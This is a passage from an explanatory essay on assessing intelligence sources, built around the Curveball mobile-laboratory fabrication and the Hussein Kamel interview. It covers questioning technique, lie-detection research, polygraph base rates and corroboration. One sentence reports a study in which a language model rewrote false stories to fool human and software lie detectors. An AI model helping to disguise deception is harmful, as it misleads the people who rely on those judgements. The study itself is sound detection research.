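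Almost none of the people he had named could be reached before the war. The Iraq Survey Group identified nearly 90 people who might have taken part in a mobile program or who had links to the sites or to Curveball, and it questioned more than 60 of them. Many confirmed his account of who worked where and of some of the legitimate work that he called a cover. None offered evidence of a mobile weapons program. Staff at the company that had made fermenters and other vessels for Al Hakam denied making parts for mobile units.

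These denials are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Anyone who admitted to making biological weapons might have gone to prison, and the investigators found some of the engineers evasive. They could not tell whether these engineers were hiding a mobile program, hiding something else or just afraid. It was more damaging to Curveball's account that none of the supposed designers knew who he was, although he claimed to have developed the units with them. An engineer with something to hide would have had much less reason to deny knowing a former colleague than to deny the program. The designers' answers also fit what investigators learned about Curveball's career. He was a recent graduate whose employer soon fired him, so he could easily have known the names of senior engineers who had never noticed him.

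### The wall at Djerf al-Naddaf

Curveball said trailers drove in and out of a warehouse at Djerf al-Naddaf through entrances at its ends. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services saw in satellite images that a wall about six feet high blocked the route he had described. This was the most useful check available before the war, because it tested a specific claim without requiring anyone to enter Iraq or trust an Iraqi witness.

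The wall did not disprove Curveball's account in 2001, because he had left Iraq by the end of 1999 and workers might have built it after that. Older images, if any agency had them, could have shown whether the wall was there before he left. Instead, US analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. UNMOVIC inspectors visited the site in February 2003, a few days after Colin Powell's speech to the Security Council and more than five weeks before the invasion. They found a permanent wall and a warehouse for processing seed.

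Investigators from the Iraq Survey Group went to Djerf al-Naddaf six times. They found two block walls, each two metres high, which ran around three sides of the warehouse and kept vehicles away from the ends where Curveball had placed the entrances. They determined that the walls had stood since at least 1997, when the production unit was supposedly on the site. The ends of the warehouse were continuous metal sheeting, with no sign that anyone had cut an opening and closed it again. The site manager, who had worked there for years, said that the ends had never had doors.

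Curveball had also described a small building that held the power supply for the mobile units. Investigators found two small rooms that the staff said were for guards and technicians. This is weaker evidence against his account, because the investigators could not rule out that a generator had once supplied parts of the site. They also found that workers had added a low concrete wall inside the warehouse and removed an office in 1999. They might have missed other changes inside the building, but those would not have helped a trailer get past the walls outside it.

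Besides the wall, the case against Curveball rests on his claim that he was in Iraq during an accident that killed 12 people around him. He could not have made that claim by honest mistake, whereas a witness may honestly misremember which side of a building the doors were on, especially in an interview through a translator.

### Why partial access made him persuasive

The Iraq Survey Group established that Curveball had access to both the seed project and Iraq's biological weapons program. But it doubted his employment and whereabouts after 1995, and all his claims about mobile weapons came from those years.

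Curveball's early access gave him good material. The state's Chemical Engineering and Design Center had designed production lines at Al Hakam that could have made biological agents, and many of the same engineers worked on the seed plants. Hussein Kamel had ordered the seed project in 1994 to modernise Iraq's farming. The designers first considered a mobile system but chose fixed plants in buildings, basing the final design on a German-made plant in Tikrit. By 1997 they had finished ten. Someone who worked near these engineers in 1994 or 1995 could have learned their names, where they were building and something about fermenters. He might even have heard about the idea of mobile seed equipment, and would then have had to invent only what the trailers carried to describe a weapons program.

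Events that Curveball had nothing to do with also made his story look more credible. The head of the seed company told investigators that he was ordered during the December 1998 air strikes to hide seed equipment in the Mosul railway station. Anyone who saw this, in person or in a satellite image, might reasonably have wondered what the company was hiding.

Curveball passed the first checks, which a fabricator who knew nothing would probably have failed. The sites he described appeared in satellite images, the people he named were real and had the right professions, and US contractors confirmed that a plant built to his design would work. All of this would have been true even if the trailers had never existed. In December 2002, a CIA officer who distrusted him argued similarly that the supporting information showed only that he had been to the places he described, and that he might have learned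 some of what he knew from public sources. She still thought, correctly, that he had "some access to some of this information".

The better checks concern things a source could not have learned from legitimate work. Curveball could have learned where a warehouse stood and how to design a tank by working on the seed project. His claim of a fatal accident during a 1998 production run needed more scrutiny than any description of a building, because he could not have learned of it through that work. Investigators could also have divided his story by date. Once they established that he had lost his job in 1995, they could have accepted most of what he said about earlier years and asked for separate proof of everything later.

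### The captured trailers

For several months after the invasion, Curveball seemed to have been right. US-led forces found a suspicious trailer in April 2003 and a second soon afterwards. The US Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence (2006) traced how successive teams reached different conclusions about the trailers.

The first team judged that the trailer could probably be used to make biological agents on a small scale, but could not rule out a chemical or industrial purpose. The team's tests for anthrax, botulinum toxin, smallpox and five other agents were negative. A US-British team then called the trailer "probably the latest generation" of the mobile units that informants had reported. Three CIA analysts inspected the trailers in mid-May and agreed. One later said they had relied partly on the US-British team's work and partly on the trailers' resemblance to Curveball's description.

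In a paper published that month, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) also cited Curveball's identification of the trailer, which he had picked out from pictures of unrelated equipment. They listed features of the trailers that matched his account, including a control panel, a fermenter, a water tank, a holding tank and two sets of gas cylinders. He had said that one set supplied clean gas and the other captured exhaust gas to prevent detection.

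This identification was very weak evidence. If none of the other photographs showed a trailer with tanks and cylinders, anyone who had heard his story could have chosen the right one. Many kinds of chemical plant have tanks, pipes and a control panel. He also had an obvious interest in recognising something that would confirm his account. The analysts had used his story to interpret the trailers, which they then treated as support for it.

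A DIA-led team of engineers examined both trailers on 25 and 26 May. It worked out what the equipment could do, which was more useful than asking whether the trailers looked like Curveball's units. Its summary of 27 May concluded that the system could not serve as a mobile biological plant in its existing form, and that it could produce hydrogen, though with a substantial risk of explosion. The CIA still published its paper the next day. On 6 June it told the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, that its judgement had not changed, and argued that the sceptics had found no credible alternative use for the trailers. This was a poor argument, because an engineer can show that a machine will not grow bacteria without knowing what it was for.

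The DIA's full technical report gave the engineers' reasons. The trailer's five cylinders held 900 moles of gas, which is about 20 cubic metres at normal pressure. The tank could easily hold the chemicals needed to make that much gas, and the compressor could fill the cylinders in half an hour. This suited a simple chemical reaction that produced a gas. Someone could have modified the system to grow bacteria, but it would have grown them inefficiently. The engineers were more cautious about which gas the trailer had made. Several features seemed wrong for hydrogen, but the engineers could not rule it out.

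The Iraq Survey Group was more definite that the gas was hydrogen. According to the Select Committee on Intelligence, the group found that the supposed fermenter lacked 11 design features critical for producing biological agents, and that adding 10 of them would have required major rebuilding. The World's *Informant who lied about WMDs goes public* (2012) reported that the hydrogen was for filling weather balloons.

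### The recall and his admission

The CIA itself finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, according to the *Case Study*. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* puts the interview in May, but the WMD Commission's date fits better with the paperwork that followed. The interviewers confronted him with satellite images of Djerf al-Naddaf and asked how trailers could have got past the wall. He could not or would not explain how.

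On 26 May the CIA issued an assessment that Curveball had lied about his access to a mobile production project. The CIA and the Defense HUMINT Service recalled all his reports, and on 7 June the CIA and the DIA told Congress that they had done so. They said specifically that he had fabricated his claimed access. They had the best evidence on that point, because travel records were strong evidence that he had not been where he said he was. That September the Iraq Survey Group called his reliability "highly questionable" and wrote that it could not confirm the existence of a mobile program. Failing to find a trailer was weaker evidence against the program, since a search can miss one.

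Curveball admitted the fabrication in a February 2011 interview with the *Guardian*. Arab News' *Iraqi defector fabricated WMD intelligence* (2011) quoted him as saying, "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime." The following year, according to The World, a BBC producer asked him whether he had invented the intelligence, including drawings and models of the mobile laboratories, and he answered yes. He repeated the admission in another BBC documentary in 2013.

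Curveball is a proven liar, so his confession needs checking like anything else he says. Its central part is credible because it agrees with his employment history, the travel records and the wall, all of which investigators had established years earlier. No such evidence supports his explanation that he lied to free his country, which by 2011 was a more flattering motive than wanting the right to stay in Germany. Even the dates in the published account are doubtful. The *Guardian* reported that the BND first approached him in March 2000, but the US Defense Department had started circulating his reports two months earlier.

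## Questioning the source and judging truthfulness

Checking a source's job and travel dates shows what they could have known, but an interviewer has to question them to find out what they do know. An answer carries little information if the question already contained it, so the interviewer should learn as much as possible from the source before revealing any information.

### Letting the source speak first

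A good interview begins with free recall, in which the source describes everything they remember about a subject without interruption. Whatever the source says at this stage cannot have come from the interviewer's questions. The interviewer then asks open questions, such as where a machine stood, who worked on it and how the source knows. They leave names, figures and yes-or-no questions until last and use them only to fill gaps.

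The UN officials who met Hussein Kamel in Amman began well. Rolf Ekeus asked how far Iraq's nuclear program had progressed, and Kamel brought up a new project called "Sodash", where people digging had found buried equipment. Maurizio Zifferero asked what the project was for, so he had probably not heard of it.

The interviewers followed up some of Kamel's answers less carefully than others. He told them several times that Iraq was hiding two missile launchers, and he named two men who knew the location, one of them Saddam Hussein's son Qusay. But UNSCOM's note of the interview contains no question about how Kamel knew this, such as whether he had seen the launchers himself or heard about them from either man.

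Interviewers should mix in questions whose answers they already know. A wrong answer may mean that the source is lying or never had the access they claim, but a right answer is useful only if few outsiders could have given it. Interviewers can also show the source false material, which a source who wants to please may claim to recognise.

Zifferero tested Kamel with the first page of a supposed letter to him that had arrived by fax in April 1995. He praised Kamel's famous memory, showed him the page, and waited until Kamel called it false before revealing that the inspectors thought so too. If Zifferero had given his opinion first, Kamel's agreement would have been almost no evidence of his truthfulness. Kamel added that the date and the first phrase were wrong and that the forger was possibly Egyptian. It was still a fairly easy test. Kamel might also have disowned a genuine letter if it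 incriminated him, and nobody asked him what the correct opening phrase would have been.

An interviewer can test a source's knowledge only with facts the interviewer has not already revealed. Kamel said that Iraq had ordered gyroscopes, the instruments that keep a missile on course, from Britain, and he asked whether the inspectors knew. Nikita Smidovich replied by naming the buyer, the buyer's company and the main British manufacturer, so UNSCOM could no longer use those names to check what Kamel knew. Kamel's remarks about Ukraine were more valuable because he said twice that Iraq had gone there for help with gyroscopes before Smidovich told him that UNSCOM held an agreement between the two countries. Kamel had volunteered information that matched a document in the inspectors' files, which is good evidence that he knew about the missile program.

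### Prompted answers in the Kamel interview

Ekeus asked Kamel whether Iraq had filled any missile warheads with biological agents. Kamel said it had, "but very few". Ekeus then suggested 25, the number Iraq had declared five days earlier, and Kamel said yes. Kamel's own description, "very few", could mean five or 50. He may have known there were 25, but he might equally have agreed to 20 or 30. If Ekeus had asked how many, an answer close to 25 would have supported Iraq's declaration, and an answer of 60 would have given UNSCOM a discrepancy to investigate.

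Prompts help when a source can describe something but not name it. Kamel said the buried equipment came from a project on the river, at a site that had since been destroyed. Zifferero suggested the site was Tarmiya, and Kamel accepted this. Kamel also remembered that Rihab Taha, who headed the work on bacterial weapons, had once had a boss from the university. Smidovich suggested the name Hindawi, and Kamel agreed. In both cases, only the description counts as Kamel's evidence, because the interviewers supplied the names. After a prompt like this, the interviewer should ask for something new. Kamel added that Hindawi had stayed until the anthrax research was complete, which an investigator could try to check.

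Kamel's answer about Ebola was even weaker evidence. Ekeus asked whether Iraq had researched the Ebola virus and haemorrhagic fevers. Kamel said yes, but added that he did not recall medical names. He had just given much the same reply about fungal toxins. Someone summarising the interview in a hurry could easily have written that a senior defector had confirmed Iraqi research on Ebola.

Kamel did not agree with everything his questioners suggested. He said the centrifuges used only 20 kilowatts of power, and when Zifferero told him he meant megawatts, he repeated kilowatts. When Smidovich asked about Chinese involvement in the missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres, Kamel said a Czech professor had helped with it. Ekeus suggested that Iraq had wanted parachutes on its warheads to spread chemical or biological agents. Kamel replied that such warheads exploded before impact and described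 the fuses.

These answers show that Kamel was not just being agreeable when he talked about engineering. They do little to support his answers on biological weapons, a subject he knew less well and on which he accepted most of what the inspectors suggested. A source who rejects a suggestion is giving their own answer, but that answer may still be false. Kamel also rejected Zifferero's account of the crash nuclear project, even though the account was true.

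Interviewers can influence an answer without suggesting one. Kamel changed his date for the destruction of the biological weapons just after Smidovich objected that the inspectors had found no traces of it. He may have been correcting himself, or he may have been looking for an answer that would explain the missing traces. It is impossible to tell which, because Smidovich had told him what the problem was.

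The officials also questioned Kamel's aide, Major Ezzeddin, in Kamel's presence. Kamel called him in to discuss the major's farm after saying it had been used to hide missile moulds. Ezzeddin may well have been telling the truth, but he was unlikely to contradict his general to his face. Interviewers should question companions separately, before they can compare answers.

### Repeating questions and keeping a record

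Each time Kamel returned to the subject of the launchers that evening, he said there were two. He described their condition twice, and both times he said one was complete and the other in pieces. Other details changed. He first said that the Special Forces had hidden them, then that the Special Guards had. He said they were with a set of computer disks, but later said that they "are moved".

Asking a source to repeat a story after several weeks is a harder test than asking an hour later, especially about details that a liar would not have thought to memorise. The test is still far from decisive, because honest people forget things and remember new ones, and a careful liar can rehearse. The interviewer should look at which details have changed and what the source has heard in the meantime. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, a CIA officer who distrusted Curveball was suspicious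 of the significant "improvement" in his reporting over time. An honest source's account may also improve as the questions get better, but new details are more worrying if they appear just after the interviewers have shown an interest in them.

To see this, an investigator needs a record of every question and answer in the original words. UNSCOM's note is only an English summary, but it separates most questions from answers, so a reader can see that Ekeus supplied the number 25. After Smidovich listed the companies involved in the gyroscope order, Kamel "mumbled something in Arabic", which the note doesn't translate. Near the end, the interpreter added his own remark about Iraq and Iran. With a recording, a second translator could have checked both passages.

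The CIA did not have transcripts of the questions and answers from Curveball's interviews. It asked for them on 24 January 2003, three years after the first reports and twelve days before Colin Powell's speech to the Security Council, and wanted them within three days. On the third day, its officers abroad were still trying to get them. Without the transcripts, analysts could not tell which details Curveball had volunteered and which his interviewers had suggested.

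### How well people detect lies

Interviewers may also rely on their impression of whether someone is lying. In most experiments, these impressions are only slightly more accurate than guessing. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether strangers were lying. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but much of this variation came from small samples. Half the groups scored between 50% and 58%.

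The judges correctly identified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. Because they mistook the other 39% of the truths for lies, they were only about 1.2 times as likely to call a statement a lie when it was one as when it was true.

Overall accuracy also depends on the share of statements that are lies, which was half in most of these experiments. If nine in ten statements were true and people judged them the same way, they would be right about 60% of the time without being any better at spotting lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data and examines the effects of this even split.

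Professional experience does not seem to help people detect lies. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) reviewed 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students. More confident participants were not significantly more accurate either. After the CIA questioned Curveball in March 2004, it gave his "general demeanor" as one reason for disbelieving him. The CIA was right to disbelieve him, but his failure to explain the wall at Djerf al-Naddaf was a much better reason. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, as an honest asylum seeker would be.

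What people say is more revealing than how they behave. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, ran nine studies in which people judged statements by a single good cue, usually the amount of detail. In several, students described what they had just been doing on campus, and the liars, who had staged the theft of an exam, pretended to have had an ordinary visit. In two of these studies, people who used any cue they liked were right 50–52% of the time. Those who judged only how detailed or checkable a statement was would have been right 65–70% of the time.

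In another of the studies, four interviewers questioned 44 people, scored each account from 0 to 10 for detail, and judged it honest if it scored at least 6. They correctly classified 91% of the honest accounts and 67% of the false ones.

Psychologists measure such differences with an effect size, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. In the two campus studies, ratings of detail separated truths from lies with an effect size of 1.11, compared with 0.06 for unguided judgements. The accounts themselves differ less than the ratings do. Truth-tellers typically give more details than liars, with an effect size of 0.55, according to *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021).

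In *The Verifiability Approach*, Palena, Caso and colleagues found that honest people gave more details that an interviewer could check, such as a card payment or a named witness, than liars did. The effect size was 0.42 across 20 comparisons with 1,532 participants. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen honest person would give more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar about 62% of the time.

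A later replication only partly supported the claim that one cue works better than several. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated part of the work with 549 people. Those who judged by detail alone were right 67% of the time when they used a fixed decision rule and 62.4% of the time when they did not. Those who used four cues, including detail, were right 64.2% of the time. Detail still seems useful, but there is little reason to think that an interviewer gains much by ignoring other cues.

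Vrij and colleagues reported that practitioners often say the total number of details is of no use to them. This count is hard to apply to a defector because nobody knows how many details an honest engineer should give about a secret factory.

Interviewers can also try to make lying harder by asking unexpected questions, making the interview more mentally demanding, and encouraging the source to say more. Verschuere and colleagues cite an estimate that this approach is 60% accurate, or 55% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

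Written accounts may be especially hard to judge now. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, found that people did no better than chance at spotting false stories that a language model had reworded to fool human judges. Lie-detection software also did no better than chance when the rewording was meant to fool software. The software still beat chance when the rewording was aimed at people, as did people who judged by detail when it was aimed at software.

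### Why Curveball's detail misled analysts

Curveball gave a great deal of detail. In December 2002, an aide to the CIA's deputy director listed the reasons for believing him, starting with the "detailed, technical nature of his reporting". Earlier that year, a foreign intelligence service had told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators and that his reports contained inconsistencies. The service was still inclined to believe a significant part of them because of his technical descriptions.

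Detail helps distinguish truth from lies in the experiments because honest participants remember something they did, while liars have to make up at least part of what they describe. Curveball could draw much of his detail from his real work and more from his training. A chemical engineer can work out the size of a tank and the layout of its pipes without having seen the tank. Verschuere and colleagues had tested their method only on accounts of personal experiences, by people who were able and willing to describe them in detail. They warned that liars might add detail when the stakes were higher.

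The number of details he gave about the trailers was therefore poor evidence that they existed. His interviewers could have learned more by asking, for example, who found the bodies after the supposed fatal accident, where the survivors went that night and who replaced the dead. A clever liar could have answered these questions too, but each answer would have given investigators another person or date to check.

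A checkable detail is much more useful once someone has checked it. Curveball's precise description of the entrances at Djerf al-Naddaf would have counted in his favour in an experiment that scored checkable details, but a check at the site showed it was wrong.

### The polygraph and the problem of rare guilt

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses the results to judge whether the person is lying. Fear and anxiety can produce the same responses in someone telling the truth. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, concluded that tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truths at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". The 57 studies behind this conclusion mostly used staged crimes and, according to the review, almost certainly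 overestimated accuracy in real investigations.

The reviewers imagined an agency that tests 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. They assumed that the test was more accurate than the research gave any reason to expect. Even then, the agency could not set it both to catch most of the spies and to accuse few loyal employees.

| How the agency sets the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
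|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| To limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

On the first setting, the test catches 80% of the 10 spies and wrongly fails 16% of the 9,990 loyal employees. Of the 1,606 people who fail, only about one in 200 is a spy, because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy. On the second setting, about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but eight of the 10 spies pass.

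The result would be different if liars were more common. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 out of 100 defectors had invented their main claim and that the test worked as it does on the first setting. About 24 of the liars would fail, along with 11 of the 70 honest defectors, so roughly two-thirds of those who failed would be lying. A failed test would be a good reason to investigate further, but rejecting the account of everyone who failed would exclude 11 honest witnesses and still miss six liars.

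The figures for defectors could be considerably worse. The National Research Council found some evidence that truthful people may react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. Many asylum seekers are in that position. A hostile service could also train an agent to control the responses the polygraph measures. The test also cannot detect a false rumour that the source sincerely believes.

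The reviewers thought polygraph tests could still help get people to admit things, because people who believe the machine works may confess. Investigators would then need to check the confession like any other claim.

### What the experiments cannot show about defectors

In the research Bond and DePaulo reviewed, a typical statement lasted 52 seconds. The judge was usually a student who had never met the speaker and had no special incentive to get the answer right. More than half of the speaker groups had no particular reason to lie well. Germany's foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball on and off for more than a year and a half. Its officers could return to earlier answers and look things up between meetings, but he could also learn what interested them and prepare. The experiments cannot show whether so much time helps the officers or the source more.

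It is also unclear what higher stakes would do. A student who lies badly may lose a small reward, while a defector may lose the right to stay in a safe country or put relatives at home in danger. Fear of these consequences might make a liar easier to catch, but it might also make the liar prepare more thoroughly, or make an honest person so nervous or guarded that they seem to be lying.

Memory is a further problem, because the students in the campus studies had to account for the last 15 minutes, while Kamel was talking about orders he had given four years earlier. Honest people forget a great deal in four years, and some leave things out to protect a colleague. An interviewer who expected honest accounts to be detailed could easily disbelieve them.

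Interpreters make detail even harder to use. An interpreter may shorten a long answer, tidy up a confused one or replace an exact technical word with a vague one. The report writer then shortens the answer again. A report may therefore lack detail because the source gave little, or because the interpreter or the writer dropped it.

Finally, researchers usually ask for a statement that is either honest or deceptive, and judges only have to say which it is. But Kamel told the truth about the centrifuge site and lied about the crash nuclear project within a few minutes.

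## Finding independent evidence and calculating what it adds

A source can tell the truth about one thing and lie about the next, so even good questioning cannot settle whether a particular claim is true, and an investigator also has to look for support elsewhere. Independent corroboration is evidence that does not derive from the same source and would be unlikely to exist if the claim were false. A second report adds nothing if its author heard the story from the first source. A genuine photograph of a warehouse adds little if the warehouse would be there even if the claim were false. In 2002 US analysts thought they had plenty of support for Curveball's claims about mobile laboratories, but hardly any of it was both independent of him and unlikely to exist if he was lying.

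### When two sources count as two

*From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on applying probability theory to intelligence from human sources, defines two sources as independent if no information has passed between them. In its example, a person asked for a seven-digit code cannot remember it and guesses. That guess is worthless on its own. But if another person, who has never communicated with the first, guesses the same seven digits, the chance of a coincidence is one in ten million. Unless the number is a familiar one, such as a taxi firm's, both people have probably seen the code.

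Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence than agreement on specific details. Two people who answer by tossing coins will both say yes a quarter of the time, and it takes seven people to bring the chance that all say yes below 1%. A second Iraqi engineer who independently described the same tanks, layout and fatal accident as Curveball would have provided powerful evidence. Saying only that Iraq had mobile laboratories would have added much less, because the idea was easy to guess or hear from others.

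Detail from a single source, by contrast, should lower a story's initial probability, because it adds ways for the story to be false. A story about seven mobile factories at named sites should start out as less probable than the plain claim that Iraq has some biological weapons. Yet analysts found Curveball's story more convincing because it was so elaborate.

Two sources can still be independent if one influences whether the other talks but not what they say. For example, an investigator may persuade a reluctant witness to talk by saying that a colleague already has, without revealing what the colleague said. Even two people who have never met may not be independent, because both may be repeating the same newspaper article.

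People who want the same thing may also tell the same false story without having spoken to each other. Before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, Maronite Christian sources assured the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the Lebanese would welcome its troops as liberators. The losing side in a civil war has good reason to say this to any possible ally, so hearing it from several sources showed little more than that they wanted help.

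In circular reporting, one original claim arrives through several channels and is counted as several claims. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* gives an example from the nuclear part of the case against Iraq. In late 2001 and early 2002, a liaison service sent the CIA three reports about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, one of them with the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about the same deal. An analyst could have counted the documents as confirmation of the reports. But when the IAEA obtained copies, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that the three original reports were based on the forged documents.

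### The four sources on mobile laboratories

In the October 2002 estimate, the US agencies attributed their judgement that Iraq had mobile production facilities to "multiple sensitive sources". There were four.

| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | Main claim | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | Iraq had several mobile units, and one had started production in 1997 | His employment and travel records later refuted his claimed access |
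| An asylum seeker | One, in June 2001 | Iraq had transportable facilities for making biological agents | He flatly contradicted this in October 2003 |
| A source from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein | One, in 2002 | Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories to evade inspectors | The Defense HUMINT Service had warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator |
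| A fourth source | One | Iraq had fermentation units on trucks and railway cars | A single report, with the details still classified |

Curveball had therefore supplied about 97% of the reports. The agencies should not have counted the Iraqi National Congress source at all. They counted him partly because nobody had withdrawn his report when the warning went out. Without him, the only sources besides Curveball were two people with one report each.

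The asylum seeker might have recanted even if his first account was true. CIA analysts asked the Defense HUMINT Service to find out why he had recanted, but it gave them no further information. Testimony from a witness who has both affirmed and denied a claim is very weak evidence for or against it.

Analysts needed to know how the asylum seeker and the fourth source had each learned of the facilities before counting either as independent of Curveball. Someone who had seen a facility would be a second witness, but someone who had heard about it from other Iraqi exiles might be repeating Curveball's story or a rumour he had used.

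The asylum seeker had also reported that Iraq was filling warheads at a transportable facility near Baghdad, but satellite images showed no such equipment there. Analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding the activity from the satellites. The CIA aide who listed the reasons for believing Curveball in December 2002 included a second émigré's report that munitions had received biological agent from a mobile facility parked at an armaments centre south of Baghdad. This was apparently the asylum seeker's report, so the aide was using one unconfirmed story to support another.

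The phrase "multiple sensitive sources" was literally true, but readers could not tell from it how unequal the sources were. The agencies had been clearer in December 2000, when they wrote of "credible reporting from a single source". By July 2002 they were telling senior policymakers that Iraq had mobile facilities "according to defectors". That claim was based on three defectors, but Curveball supplied nearly all of the information.

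Even senior CIA officers did not realise how much depended on Curveball. In autumn 2002 the chief of the division that dealt with Curveball's handlers learned that he might be a fabricator. The chief thought this was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other reporting and could not imagine that Curveball was "it". James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's clandestine operations, later said he did not recall knowing that December how central Curveball was. An aide who did know told the WMD Commission that without Curveball the biological assessment had one other human source, "but not much more".

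The large number of reports probably made this harder to see. The WMD Commission noted that repeated items on one topic in the president's daily intelligence briefings seem to confirm each other even if they all come from the same person. A more useful summary would have said how many people supplied the reports, how many came from each person, and how each claimed to have learned the information.

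Analysts were also reassured that foreign services agreed with them. The aide wrote that all the services at a meeting in 2001 had judged Curveball's core reporting "reliable". But at least one foreign service, which warned the CIA in April 2002 about his behaviour, was receiving his reports. When agencies read the same reports and agree, they are giving several opinions on one witness. One service had recently reaffirmed its confidence but would not describe any sources who might corroborate him. The CIA could not tell whether those sources existed or, if they did, whether they had heard the story from Curveball.

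### Evidence that would have existed anyway

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a witness would give a certain report 60% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the report has a likelihood ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally probable either way and should not change anyone's confidence in the claim. Evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

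US analysts showed that a good deal of evidence fitted Curveball's story. This established only that the evidence was probable if he was telling the truth, and they also needed to ask how probable it was if he was lying.

Satellite images of the buildings Curveball described would have looked almost the same if he had invented the trailers, so their likelihood ratio for the claim that Iraq was making biological agents was close to 1. The images were better evidence that he knew something about the sites, since a stranger to Iraq would probably have got more of the locations wrong. One facility on the aide's list was a Baghdad office building that housed administrators linked to weapons programs, which did not help confirm that a mobile laboratory existed.

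Facts from public sources were no better as evidence, because a liar who had done some reading would have got them right, just as an honest engineer would. In January 2003, shortly before Colin Powell addressed the Security Council, CIA officers passed on the German service's worry that Curveball might have lacked first-hand knowledge and that many of his reports contained nothing secret. They added that the information analysts had corroborated was in published literature or came from images of places that might not have been restricted.

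UNSCOM's discovery of Iraqi military documents about "mobile fermentation" was more useful, because the documents came from Iraq's own files and concerned the central idea in Curveball's story. Such documents were more likely to exist if Iraq had built mobile units than if nobody there had ever thought of them. But Iraqi officers might equally have discussed the idea and dropped it. Curveball might also have heard about it from the engineers he worked with, in which case the documents would show where he got the idea for his story. The documents made a mobile program somewhat more probable but did little to show that he had worked on one.

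The aide's list also included US contractors' "confirmation/replication" of the design, with the words "it works". Even a successful test would have had a ratio only a little above 1, because a trained chemical engineer can invent a workable plant. But it is doubtful that any test took place. Leitenberg (2006) concluded in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings, which graphic artists at Battelle, a research company, had made under a CIA contract. Nobody seems to have built a mock-up or produced any agent, even a harmless substitute.

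According to Leitenberg, the drawings were based on the equipment that the CIA and its contractor thought such trailers would need, not on detailed descriptions from Curveball. If so, they showed what American specialists would have built, and their agreement with Curveball's story could not confirm it. John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director at the time, gave a different account in 2005. He said that an independent laboratory had assessed the processes Curveball described as "workable engineering designs". Leitenberg thought McLaughlin was probably referring to the same drawings, but allowed that later information might show otherwise. Powell showed the drawings to the Security Council, where they may have made the trailers seem much better documented than they were.

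Better evidence would have been hard to explain without a secret program, like the 39 tonnes of growth medium that UNSCOM traced in 1995. That evidence did not depend on any witness's word. Comparable evidence for Curveball's story might have included a supplier's invoice for fermenters built to fit a trailer, anthrax spores from one of the sites, or death records for the 12 workers he said had died in 1998.

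### How contrary evidence became support

Before the war, analysts used Iraqi deception to explain the wall at Djerf al-Naddaf and why years of searches had found no mobile units. They had some reason to suspect deception, because Iraq had disguised Al Hakam as a feed plant and had fooled inspectors about its missiles and nerve agents. But they erred in using deception to explain whatever they failed to find, and then treating the failure as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding things.

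A failed search cannot support a claim that weapons exist. Suppose Iraq could hide mobile units so well that inspectors would miss them 90% of the time. If there were no units, inspectors would always find nothing. The likelihood ratio of finding nothing is therefore 0.9, which is slight evidence that the units did not exist. Better hiding would bring the ratio closer to 1, but never above it.

By the same logic, if a clear route into the warehouse would have made analysts more confident in Curveball, the wall blocking that route should have made them less confident. Someone who thinks a claim is 60% likely before looking at an image cannot expect every possible result to raise that figure, because the 60% is already an average over those results. If a clear route would raise it to 70%, a blocked one has to lower it below 60%.

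Analysts could still have suggested that the wall was a temporary decoy, but they would have needed evidence for that too. Iraq would have had to know or guess that satellites were watching this particular building, put up a wall to mislead anyone viewing the images, and open a way through whenever a trailer moved. Each extra assumption made the whole story less probable. If the wall was a decoy, some images should also have shown a gap in it. The analysts "set that information aside" instead of testing the theory.

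Analysts made a similar mistake about high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most US agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as tubes for conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq explained that the new tubes were also for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The *Case Study* concluded that analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved". The Iraq Survey Group later found that rockets were the best explanation.

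An investigator can guard against this by writing down, before a search begins or an image arrives, which results would count against the claim and by how much. A search can support the claim only if some possible result would count against it.

### Iraqi officials who reportedly denied the weapons

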